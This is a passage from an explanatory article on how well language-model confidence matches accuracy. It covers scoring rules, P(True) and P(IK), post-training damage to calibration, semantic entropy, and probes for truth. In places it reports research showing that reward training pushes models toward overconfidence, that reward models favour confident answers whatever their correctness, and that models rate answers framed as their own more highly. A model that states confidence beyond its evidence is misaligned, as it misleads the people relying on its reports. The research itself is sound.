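and its slope is (q − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)). The slope is zero only at q = p, so the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule. The same holds with four options, or with a hundred thousand tokens.

Training changes q indirectly, through the raw score the network computes for each token. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. The average slope of the loss with respect to the answer's raw score is q − p, or 0.1 in the example. This is the calibration gap, so the average slope is zero when q equals p.

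A real network can't adjust each group of questions separately, but it may not need to. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers a crude adjustment that multiplies every probability above some threshold by the same factor, then rescales the total to one. If the model puts 80% of its probability above the threshold but only 75% of actual text falls there, a factor slightly below one will reduce the loss. If training can no longer improve the model even in this way, there must be almost no gap between the two percentages at that threshold. This is a weaker property than a low ECE, which combines the gaps at all levels of confidence.

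Calibration is only a small part of what lowers the loss. Suppose the model learns to split the same questions into two halves, one where its answer is right 90% of the time and one where it is right 30% of the time. Using those probabilities lowers the mean loss from 0.673 to 0.468 nats. This reduction of 0.205 nats is about nine times as large as the reduction from correcting 70% to 60%.

### Badly calibrated models in 2020

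Training on a proper scoring rule did not always produce calibrated answers. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three leading models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2. They calculated the probability of each candidate answer's full wording and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one.

The T5 model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) was 31% accurate on a group of multiple-choice datasets, with an ECE of 0.231. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question answering, was 77% accurate, with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder set covering many subjects, its accuracy fell to 44% and its ECE rose to 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. For example, when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it gave almost 100% to respiration and almost 0% to photosynthesis, the correct answer.

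Calibration was poor partly because of how the answers were worded. For a question about someone who had practised for months for a driving test, the model assigned a probability of 0.04 to the correct option, "devoted", but would have assigned 0.94 to the near-synonym "dedicated". Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases improved calibration somewhat.

UnifiedQA's question-answering training also used the logarithmic loss, so the choice of loss can't explain the result. A likely reason is that the loss applies only to the training examples. Once a network has memorized those answers, it can lower the loss by raising its confidence towards 100%, which leaves it overconfident on new questions. This is less likely when a model trains on so much text that it sees most of it only a few times. Jiang and colleagues found that the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was both more accurate and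 better calibrated than the smaller one, and suggested that language models differ from image classifiers in this way because they have so much training data.

### Multiple choice, P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results from Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They listed the options with letters, as in a multiple-choice exam, and asked for only the letter. The model could then compare the options before choosing, and each answer was a single token, so its probability wasn't split among paraphrases.

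In this format, the largest model's points lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration generally improved with model size and the number of solved examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, so easy questions alone didn't explain the good calibration.

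Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Ranking concrete answers is apparently easier for these models than recognising that all of them are wrong. The models did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on a mix of correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

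Kadavath and colleagues then had the models evaluate their own answers. After a model answered a question freely, they put its answer into a new prompt with two labels to choose from, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of (A), which they call P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated, mostly by correcting the scale of the probabilities rather than by better separating right answers from wrong ones. Including several of the model's other attempts at the question also helped, especially when answers were short.

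P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, calculated before it answers. It isn't a token probability, so the researchers had to train the model to produce it. They sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them, then added an output to the network and trained the whole model to predict the share of correct answers. The table shows how the largest model did after training on trivia alone, and after training on every task listed except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

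| Test questions | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier score | Broader training: AUROC | Broader training: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

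After training on trivia, the model's estimated probabilities of answering correctly, called P(IK), ranked the arithmetic questions very well, but their Brier score was poor because they were on the wrong scale. P(IK) could also respond to information absent from its training. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, but rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

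P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. The first model's P(IK) averaged 46% on trivia questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the second model got right. The second model's P(IK) averaged 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the first got right. Each model's P(IK) therefore carried some information about that particular model, but not much.

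### Why training for reward harms calibration

All of those results come from base models, but the chatbots people use have gone through post-training. OpenAI published the best-known comparison, for GPT-4, in 2023, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the plots. On a selection of MMLU questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards.

The arithmetic of rewards accounts for a change in this direction. According to *RL-ARC* (2026), a standard reward for teaching models to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose "True" has a 60% chance of being the correct answer to a question, and the model chooses "True" with probability q. Its expected reward is

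0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The expected reward is 0.52 when q is 60% and 0.60 when q is 100%. The model gets the highest expected reward by always choosing "True", although it will then be right only 60% of the time. Under the logarithmic loss, giving 100% to a wrong answer would bring an infinite penalty, but under this reward the penalty is no larger than for giving a wrong answer 60%.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) restores the missing penalty by having the model write down its confidence and subtracting the Brier score, the squared error of that confidence, from the reward. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the model does best to report p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model still does best by choosing the more likely answer. In the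 paper's experiments, this substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high. However, the method scores the confidence the model writes out, so it doesn't directly repair token probabilities.

Rewards based on human preferences can harm calibration further. Post-training often uses a second network, a reward model, to predict which responses people will like. A 2025 study by Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

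Two direct comparisons support the idea that the training objective matters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on identical data in different ways. Training on example answers with the logarithmic loss restored calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged, giving an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 across seven tasks. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which groups whole sampled answers by meaning, compared a base model with two models trained from it. The one trained only on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one also trained on human preferences, with a loss that is not a proper scoring rule, was badly miscalibrated.

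### Models of 2025 and 2026

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how much calibration recent models lose in post-training. They tested the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. They calculated the ECE over all four options of every question, not just the chosen one. For the final column, they also put each question in the chat format that users normally see.

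| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, chat | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained | ECE: post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
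| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and post-training caused most of the increase. P(True) also became worse calibrated, most of all in the small Gemma model, where its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.65. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that P(True) was 16 points higher on average when the chat format presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's, even though the answer was equally likely to be correct.

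*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 open models on four multiple-choice datasets. In most model families, post-training led the model to put nearly all its probability on one label for almost every question. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence, because a score that hardly varies can't show which answers are doubtful. Such a score can still have a low ECE, as forecaster A's constant 65% did.

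The damage varies by model. The post-trained Mistral models showed little of it. Among models that write out their reasoning first, gpt-oss and Magistral committed to one option early and ended with extreme probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their calibration was about as good as that of their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but couldn't check because those methods aren't public.

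It is also unclear how often the damage can be undone. Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired one post-trained model by dividing all its raw scores by 2.5, which spreads the probabilities out. Müller and colleagues argue that rescaling won't help once the scores no longer separate doubtful answers from safe ones. In current models, token probabilities match accuracy well mainly when base models answer multiple-choice questions, so a chatbot's probabilities may not match its accuracy.

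### Calibrated about the text or about the truth?

Even a base model is trained to predict the next token in a text, and texts can be wrong. If 80% of writers give one answer to each of 100 questions and 20% give another, the model gets the lowest loss by assigning the popular answer a probability of 80%. If the popular answer is correct on 80 of the questions, the model is calibrated about the truth as well as the text. But the popular answers to another 100 questions with the same split might be mostly myths, with only 10 correct. The model would predict the text equally well, but its confidence in those answers would be 70 percentage points too high.

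Calibration about truth therefore depends on how often popular answers are correct. Exam questions are a favourable case, because the letter printed after "Answer:" is usually the right one. This may largely explain why base models do so well on multiple choice. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say" in their analysis.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to test whether a model gives the true answer or a common false one. *DISCO* (2025) cites a question about which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often respond "Gillette", probably because they have read the company's advertising slogan, when the correct response is that there is no objective answer. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA too, as long as they saw lettered options. This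 is evidence against the crudest view, that a model always favours the most common phrase. But writers also debunk myths, and a model could have learned that the debunking answer is the likely one in a quiz. We would therefore expect good calibration in this format both from a model that tracks the truth and from one that is good at predicting answer keys.

True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more cautious than false ones, which are short and blunt. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this difference in style to reach an AUROC of 0.731. In the same study, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an AUROC of 0.311, which means it usually scored the misconception higher than the truth. A high score on these questions may partly reflect sensitivity to cautious wording.

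Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, used a cleaner design. They gave base models claims labelled true or false, where the true ones sounded true and the false ones sounded false, such as the true claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned from the examples to judge whether a claim sounds true would get these wrong, while one that had learned to judge whether it is true could get them right.

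Wen and colleagues repeated the test on copies of the model OLMo3 saved at many points in its training. The model switched back and forth between following what sounds true and following what is true, even late in training. It could evidently tell the two apart, but further training on the same kind of text didn't make it do so reliably.

Predicting text well can require a model to produce falsehoods. If a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, the best prediction spreads the probability over the whole year, and a date drawn at random from that spread will almost always be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models which predict text well should make some errors of this kind even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a program could avoid these errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying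 "I don't know". But such a program would be a poorly calibrated predictor of what people write.

### What the loss leaves open

The logarithmic loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it would work the same way on text in a language nobody could read. This loss is enough to explain why training favours calibration, without assuming that the network understands anything.

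The network may still achieve calibration by representing meaning. In the True/False example, most of the reduction in loss came from separating questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. A network might do this by recognising familiar phrases, or by having internal states about the things the questions mention. Training favours whichever method works better on the training text, and for some questions that could well be having such internal states.

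The size of the loss also doesn't determine which method a network uses. In another test, Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3 a few simple arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 81% of such problems after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. It had switched from doing the arithmetic to continuing the sequence and back, while its loss on ordinary text stayed stable.

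## What does agreement among sampled answers show?

Multiple-choice questions reduce an answer to one token, but people mostly ask chatbots questions without lettered options. The answer is then a phrase or a sentence, and the model spreads its probability over many ways of wording it. Researchers therefore ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. This count, called sampling consistency, is a confidence score that they can compare with accuracy.

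### From ten answers to one number

A model samples its tokens at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, with different wording each time.

| Meaning | Wordings | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Australia's capital is Canberra" and four more | 7 | 70% |
| Sydney | "Sydney", "That would be Sydney" | 2 | 20% |
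| Melbourne | "The capital is Melbourne" | 1 | 10% |

The model's answer is the meaning with the most votes, Canberra, and its confidence is that group's share, 70%.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

semantic entropy = −Σ share × ln(share).

Here the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed. Grouping by exact wording gives ten groups of one, with an entropy of 10 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 2.30 nats, the highest possible with ten answers. The model then seems to be guessing wildly, although seven of its ten answers mean the same thing.

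Two sets of sampled answers can have different semantic entropy even when their largest groups have the same share. Ten answers split into groups of 7 and 3 have an entropy of 0.61, and ten split into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.94, but the largest share is 70% in both. Only the share is a probability that can be calibrated. Researchers judge semantic entropy by how well it ranks answers, usually with AUROC.

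Both scores also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures raise the probabilities of the likelier tokens, so if two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 84% and 16%. The same model's sampled answers will therefore agree more often at a lower temperature, even if they are no more accurate.

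### Detecting arbitrary answers

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on six chat models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They were looking for "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one.

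They sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model, GPT-3.5, compare them. They grouped two answers together if each entailed the other, meaning that if either was true, the other had to be true. The comparison took the question into account, since an answer like "Paris" entails nothing by itself.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy by wording reached 0.691, and P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when shown its own answer, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.687, and it needed a set of marked answers, which semantic entropy did not. A simpler version of semantic entropy that counts answers without weighting them by their token probabilities did about as well.

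Longer texts are harder to compare, because a model that writes the same person's biography twice may cover family one time and career the next. Farquhar and colleagues had a program split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. The program then wrote questions that each claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again picked out the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true.

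Later work has mostly refined the measurement. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low, and a correction based on the estimated number of possible meanings fixes this. A small sample could miss some meanings. A model that chooses evenly among 20 meanings has an entropy of 3.00 nats, but the entropy measured across ten answers cannot exceed 2.30. Other methods group answers differently. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) turns each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose lists are close together. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a variant that scores how similar pairs of answers are, so that related answers count as less of a disagreement than unrelated ones.

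### Calibration and local loss optimality

A high AUROC shows that correct answers tend to have higher agreement than wrong ones, but not that answers with 70% agreement are right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple found that base models often are calibrated in this sense, and proposed an explanation.

They start with a map, B, that assigns every possible answer to a class. For the example above, B sends "It's Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" to the same class. The model's probability for a class is the total for all the strings in it:

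P(class k | question) = Σ P(answer | question), over all answers that B assigns to class k.

Nobody can list every wording, so researchers estimate this total by sampling. The model is calibrated with respect to B if, for every p, its top class is correct on a fraction p of the questions where that class has probability p.

The central theorem connects this with the logarithmic loss used in training. Suppose the top class has a probability of 70% on a group of questions but matches the correct answer on only 60%. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the top class by 0.643 and rescaling would lower the 70% to 60%. The loss on an answer has two parts, one for whether the answer belongs to the top class and one for which answer it is, given that. The adjustment doesn't change the second part, because answers inside the top class keep their relative probabilities, as do those outside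 it. The loss therefore falls by 0.023 nats per question, the same as for a True/False answer with the same gap.

A model is "locally loss-optimal" for B if no adjustment of this kind, at any level of confidence, lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for B. As with a single token, the slope of the loss is the confidence minus the share correct, so if the two differ, some adjustment lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the loss curve is bowl-shaped, no adjustment can lower the loss. An approximate version also holds, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose loss these adjustments can lower only slightly.

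### An assumption and a condition

The theorem alone doesn't imply that any actual model is calibrated, so Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that a base model has already learned any easy-to-learn adjustment that would lower its loss. They have not proved this for real language models. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and others supports the assumption for idealised training. It shows that if small networks can represent the adjustments, none of them can lower the loss of the best network in a set of slightly larger ones.

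The assumption also fits how developers work. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Those who build image classifiers care more about accuracy and often keep training while the loss on held-back images gets worse, which could explain why some of these classifiers are badly overconfident.

How easy an adjustment is depends on what the model can predict about its own answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can lower the probability of the answer "Paris", however worded, only by changing the probability of each opening according to how likely that opening is to lead to Paris. Suppose a model is asked for a country's capital. It is 70% confident in Paris, should be 60% confident, and begins its answers in one of three ways.

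| First token | Probability | Chance of ending at Paris | Multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 40% | 100% | 0.643 | 34% |
| "It's" | 40% | 75% | 0.732 | 39% |
| "Rome" | 20% | 0% | 1 | 27% |

The multiplier for each token is 1 − 0.357 × (chance of ending at Paris), and the last column shows the results rescaled to add up to 100%. After "It's", the model must make a similar correction for the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do all of this if it has access to the chances in the third column. Without those chances, the adjustment may be hard to learn, and the model may never learn it in training.

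They therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated by meaning on familiar kinds of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how often its own answers will express each meaning. It doesn't need to be able to predict which meaning is correct.

This condition can be tested without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues fitted small add-on networks to five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each add-on to predict the distribution of the base model's final answers immediately from a school mathematics question. They did this for three answer styles: a bare number, a full sentence, and chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. The base model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted the distribution well. Both prediction and calibration were poor for chain-of-thought answers and for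 the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

The smallest model's failure suggests that the condition matters, not just the general type of model. But the test covers only 15 combinations on one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between chain-of-thought and everything else.

### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues then measured calibration in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers used two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, with up to 10,000 questions from each. They sampled 50 answers to every question at a temperature of 1 and scored the results with a smoothed version of ECE.

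Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, although they got many more questions wrong. Across base models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but calibration measured from sampled answers did not improve with model size.

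Calibration based on agreement among sampled answers is poor evidence of how much a model has learned about a subject. A model that gets only 5% of a set of obscure questions right can still be calibrated if the most common answer to each question makes up about 5% of the sampled answers.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident, as one would expect from training that rewards correct or popular answers. The paper's 2025 abstract attributed this to reinforcement learning, but the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, attributes it to instruction-tuning in general. That may be too broad, since the tested model that had trained only on example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated.

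Chain-of-thought reasoning also spoiled calibration on mathematics, but it made base models underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the same answer and the other 20 give various others. Agreement is 60%, but on school mathematics the most common answer to such problems was almost always right. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer at once, so the subject itself wasn't the cause. Reasoning leads the model to answers it could not have given immediately, which is why it helps and also why the model can't predict those answers from the question.

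### Where does the meaning come from?

Researchers usually rely on something other than the model being tested to decide which answers mean the same thing. For mathematics problems answered with a number, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the number and compared the text. For factual questions, they used Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, to shorten full sentences to their core answers and to compare the answers. Qwen3-14B was 28 times as large as one of the models tested, which had half a billion parameters. A small model may therefore appear to have confidence in meanings that a larger model supplied.

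The sorting can change the result a good deal. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model, asked when a television service launched, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". GPT-3.5 put these in separate groups, as if they differed in meaning, so the answering model appeared to be confabulating. If a group of seven answers out of ten were split this way into four and three, confidence would fall from 70% to 40% and semantic entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28 nats, even though the answers were the same.

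*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic grouping of answers by meaning with a human annotator's groups. A language model checking for two-way entailment agreed with the annotator on 80% to 84% of pairs, depending on which questions were included, and a method based on distances between embeddings did about as well. Automatic grouping may also make more errors for some meanings than for others. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that this uneven reliability changes how accurately any method can estimate semantic entropy.

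However, the calibration can't come from the outside judge, which sorts the answers but doesn't affect how many there are of each kind. If a model's answers split 70 to 30 on questions where the larger group was right only 40% of the time, perfect sorting would reveal the miscalibration but not correct it. The match between shares and accuracy must come from the tested model's own probabilities.

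Those probabilities also seem to reflect some anticipation of the answer. Base models were about as well calibrated when they answered in full sentences as in single words, even though the researchers varied the sentence structure of the prompt's examples to encourage different phrasings. Their theory implies that, at the first token, the model has information about which class of answer it will give, before it has settled the wording.

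In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) found that a network's hidden states can be used to predict whether a question will produce high or low semantic entropy. They fitted a weighted sum of the hidden-state numbers at the question's last token, before the model had written anything. The predictions were good, and only slightly worse than those made from the end of a finished answer.

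Kossen and colleagues also checked that their method tracked the model's uncertainty. When they added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The predicted entropy fell too, although they had fitted the predictor only on questions without passages. They suspect that part of the method's success on one biomedical dataset came from recognising yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers. The method also predicts only how widely the answers will spread, and a model could carry that information without any indication of what the answers will be.

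The add-on networks are more relevant because they had to predict the answers themselves. Together, the two experiments suggest that base models group their possible answers roughly as people group them by meaning. This grouping resembles the lowest of Beckmann and Queloz's levels of understanding, at which a network has one internal feature for a thing, however the thing is described.

Shared words may account for some of this. Almost any sentence that gives Canberra as the answer contains the word "Canberra", so a model could predict the word and appear to predict the meaning. The two are hard to tell apart when answers are short and factual. A harder test would use answers that have the same meaning but no distinctive word in common.

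The theorem doesn't settle this either, because it holds for every map B. If B sorted answers by whether they begin with a vowel, a base model that could easily predict this about its own answers should be calibrated about vowels too. Calibration by meaning follows from the same general theory once the model can predict the relevant classes. It is evidence that the model can make those predictions, but not that training gives meaning, or truth, any special status. Whether people have supplied the understanding through the training text is a separate question.

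### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers name Sydney as Australia's capital, confidence is 100% and semantic entropy is zero, just as they would be if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues said their method could not detect such errors, and gave common misconceptions in the training text as one cause. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular myths.

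Larger models still make these errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers are all wrong in the same way. Among nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Sampling therefore misses a greater share of their errors.

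On four models, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. The second result is nearly true by definition, since a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy and no correct answer can score as more certain. The drop in P(True) is more telling because P(True) doesn't depend on counting repeated answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.67–0.85 for inconsistent errors to 0.53–0.75 for self-consistent ones.

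The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature, which was 0.5 in this study. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to a wrong one-token answer and 5% to the right one. Fifteen samples will all be wrong 96% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 46% of the time at a temperature of 1. Some errors that count as self-consistent at 0.5 would therefore show disagreement among the samples at 1.

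In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three post-trained models excerpts from company reports and asked for quantities, such as a growth rate, that the models had to work out step by step. Wang then sampled eight more answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it.

| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
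|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 58% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 30% | 5% |

Between 15% and 23% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The least accurate model made the fewest unanimous errors because its sampled answers rarely all matched. On a second set of financial questions, which were shorter and easier, unanimous errors made up 4% to 7% of all answers.

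Post-training seems to make repeated errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Qwen3-8B gave 50 such answers before post-training and 1,768 afterwards, and the number rose at least tenfold in all five pairs. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently answered wrong, 68.4% of the errors kept recurring with the same false name or fact. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones, which is close to guessing.

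That is hard to reconcile with the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues obtained, since their models were post-trained too. The later study used newer models, different questions and a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, and any of these could have contributed to the difference. Semantic entropy clearly worked on some 2023 chat models, but this is weak evidence that it will work on a current one.

In long answers, one error can also make the next look more certain. If a model has invented a birthplace for someone, it may go on to invent a school there, and new samples that continue from the same text will tend to fit the invented birthplace. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than those that began a run of errors. They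 were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858), so the method gave a weaker warning for most of the errors.

Different models often repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Widely shared myths therefore can't explain most of these errors, though Tan and colleagues didn't establish what does. *CoE* (2026) proposes a measure for such cases, where several models each have low semantic entropy but give different answers. Comparing models this way can expose an error that only one of them makes, but not a myth they all learned from the same text.

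## Do linear probes detect truth?

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, counting its answers can't reveal the mistake, so some researchers have looked for signs of error in the network's hidden states. They usually use a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state to estimate whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. Many probes do this well, at least on questions like the ones used to fit them, but it is harder to establish what they detect.

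### How to fit a probe

To build a probe for true and false statements, a researcher might run 2,000 statements through a language model, half of them true, and record one hidden state for each. She would usually take the state at the last token, because in these models the state at an earlier token can't reflect the words that come after it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probes small models including Qwen3-1.7B, in which each hidden state is a list of 2,048 numbers.

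She then labels every statement true or false and fits a logistic regression:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

probability of "true" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

The h's are the numbers in the hidden state. Training sets the weights w and the constant b to minimize the logarithmic loss on the labels. If a state had only two numbers, the weights might be 1.5 and −2, and the constant 0.5. A state of (1.2, 0.4) would then have a score of 1.8 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%.

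Finally, Kazei tests the probe on statements she held back, and repeats the process for other layers. The best results usually come from the middle of the network or somewhat later. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise the labels of a small training set, so she condenses each state to 16 numbers before training the probe.

Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model, and the probe gets its calibration from the labels. The loss is lowest only when the average probability equals the share of statements labelled true, since otherwise a small change in b would reduce the loss. Even a probe fitted to a few random numbers would be roughly calibrated. It would give every statement about the same probability, as forecaster A did with 65%.

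A probe's calibration also depends on the proportion of true statements in its training data. Researchers often balance their training sets so that half the examples are true. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on balanced data and is then used where only 20% of statements are true. If true and false statements otherwise look the same as before, the odds of truth are a quarter of what the probe implies. When the probe gives a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the correct odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.

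Many probe studies never compute a probability. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) averages the hidden states for questions the model gets right, does the same for those it gets wrong, and draws a line through the two averages. A new question's score is its position along that line. The paper evaluates these scores by AUROC, as most probe studies do. The published evidence is therefore mainly about discrimination, and getting calibrated probabilities requires fitting the scores to more labelled data.

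### True statements and correct answers

Some probes are trained to detect true statements, and others to detect whether a model's own answers are correct. Researchers write the true and false statements, so they can pair "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan" to ensure that the subject doesn't predict whether a statement is true. To train a probe for correct answers, they have the model answer questions and then mark its answers. The correct answers will tend to concern well-known subjects, so a probe can predict correctness from how well known the subject is.

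Researchers can also probe the hidden state before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model would answer correctly, worked this way. At that point the model has made no claim that could be true or false, so a successful probe predicts the model's performance rather than the truth of a statement.

### Early claims and the problem of "not"

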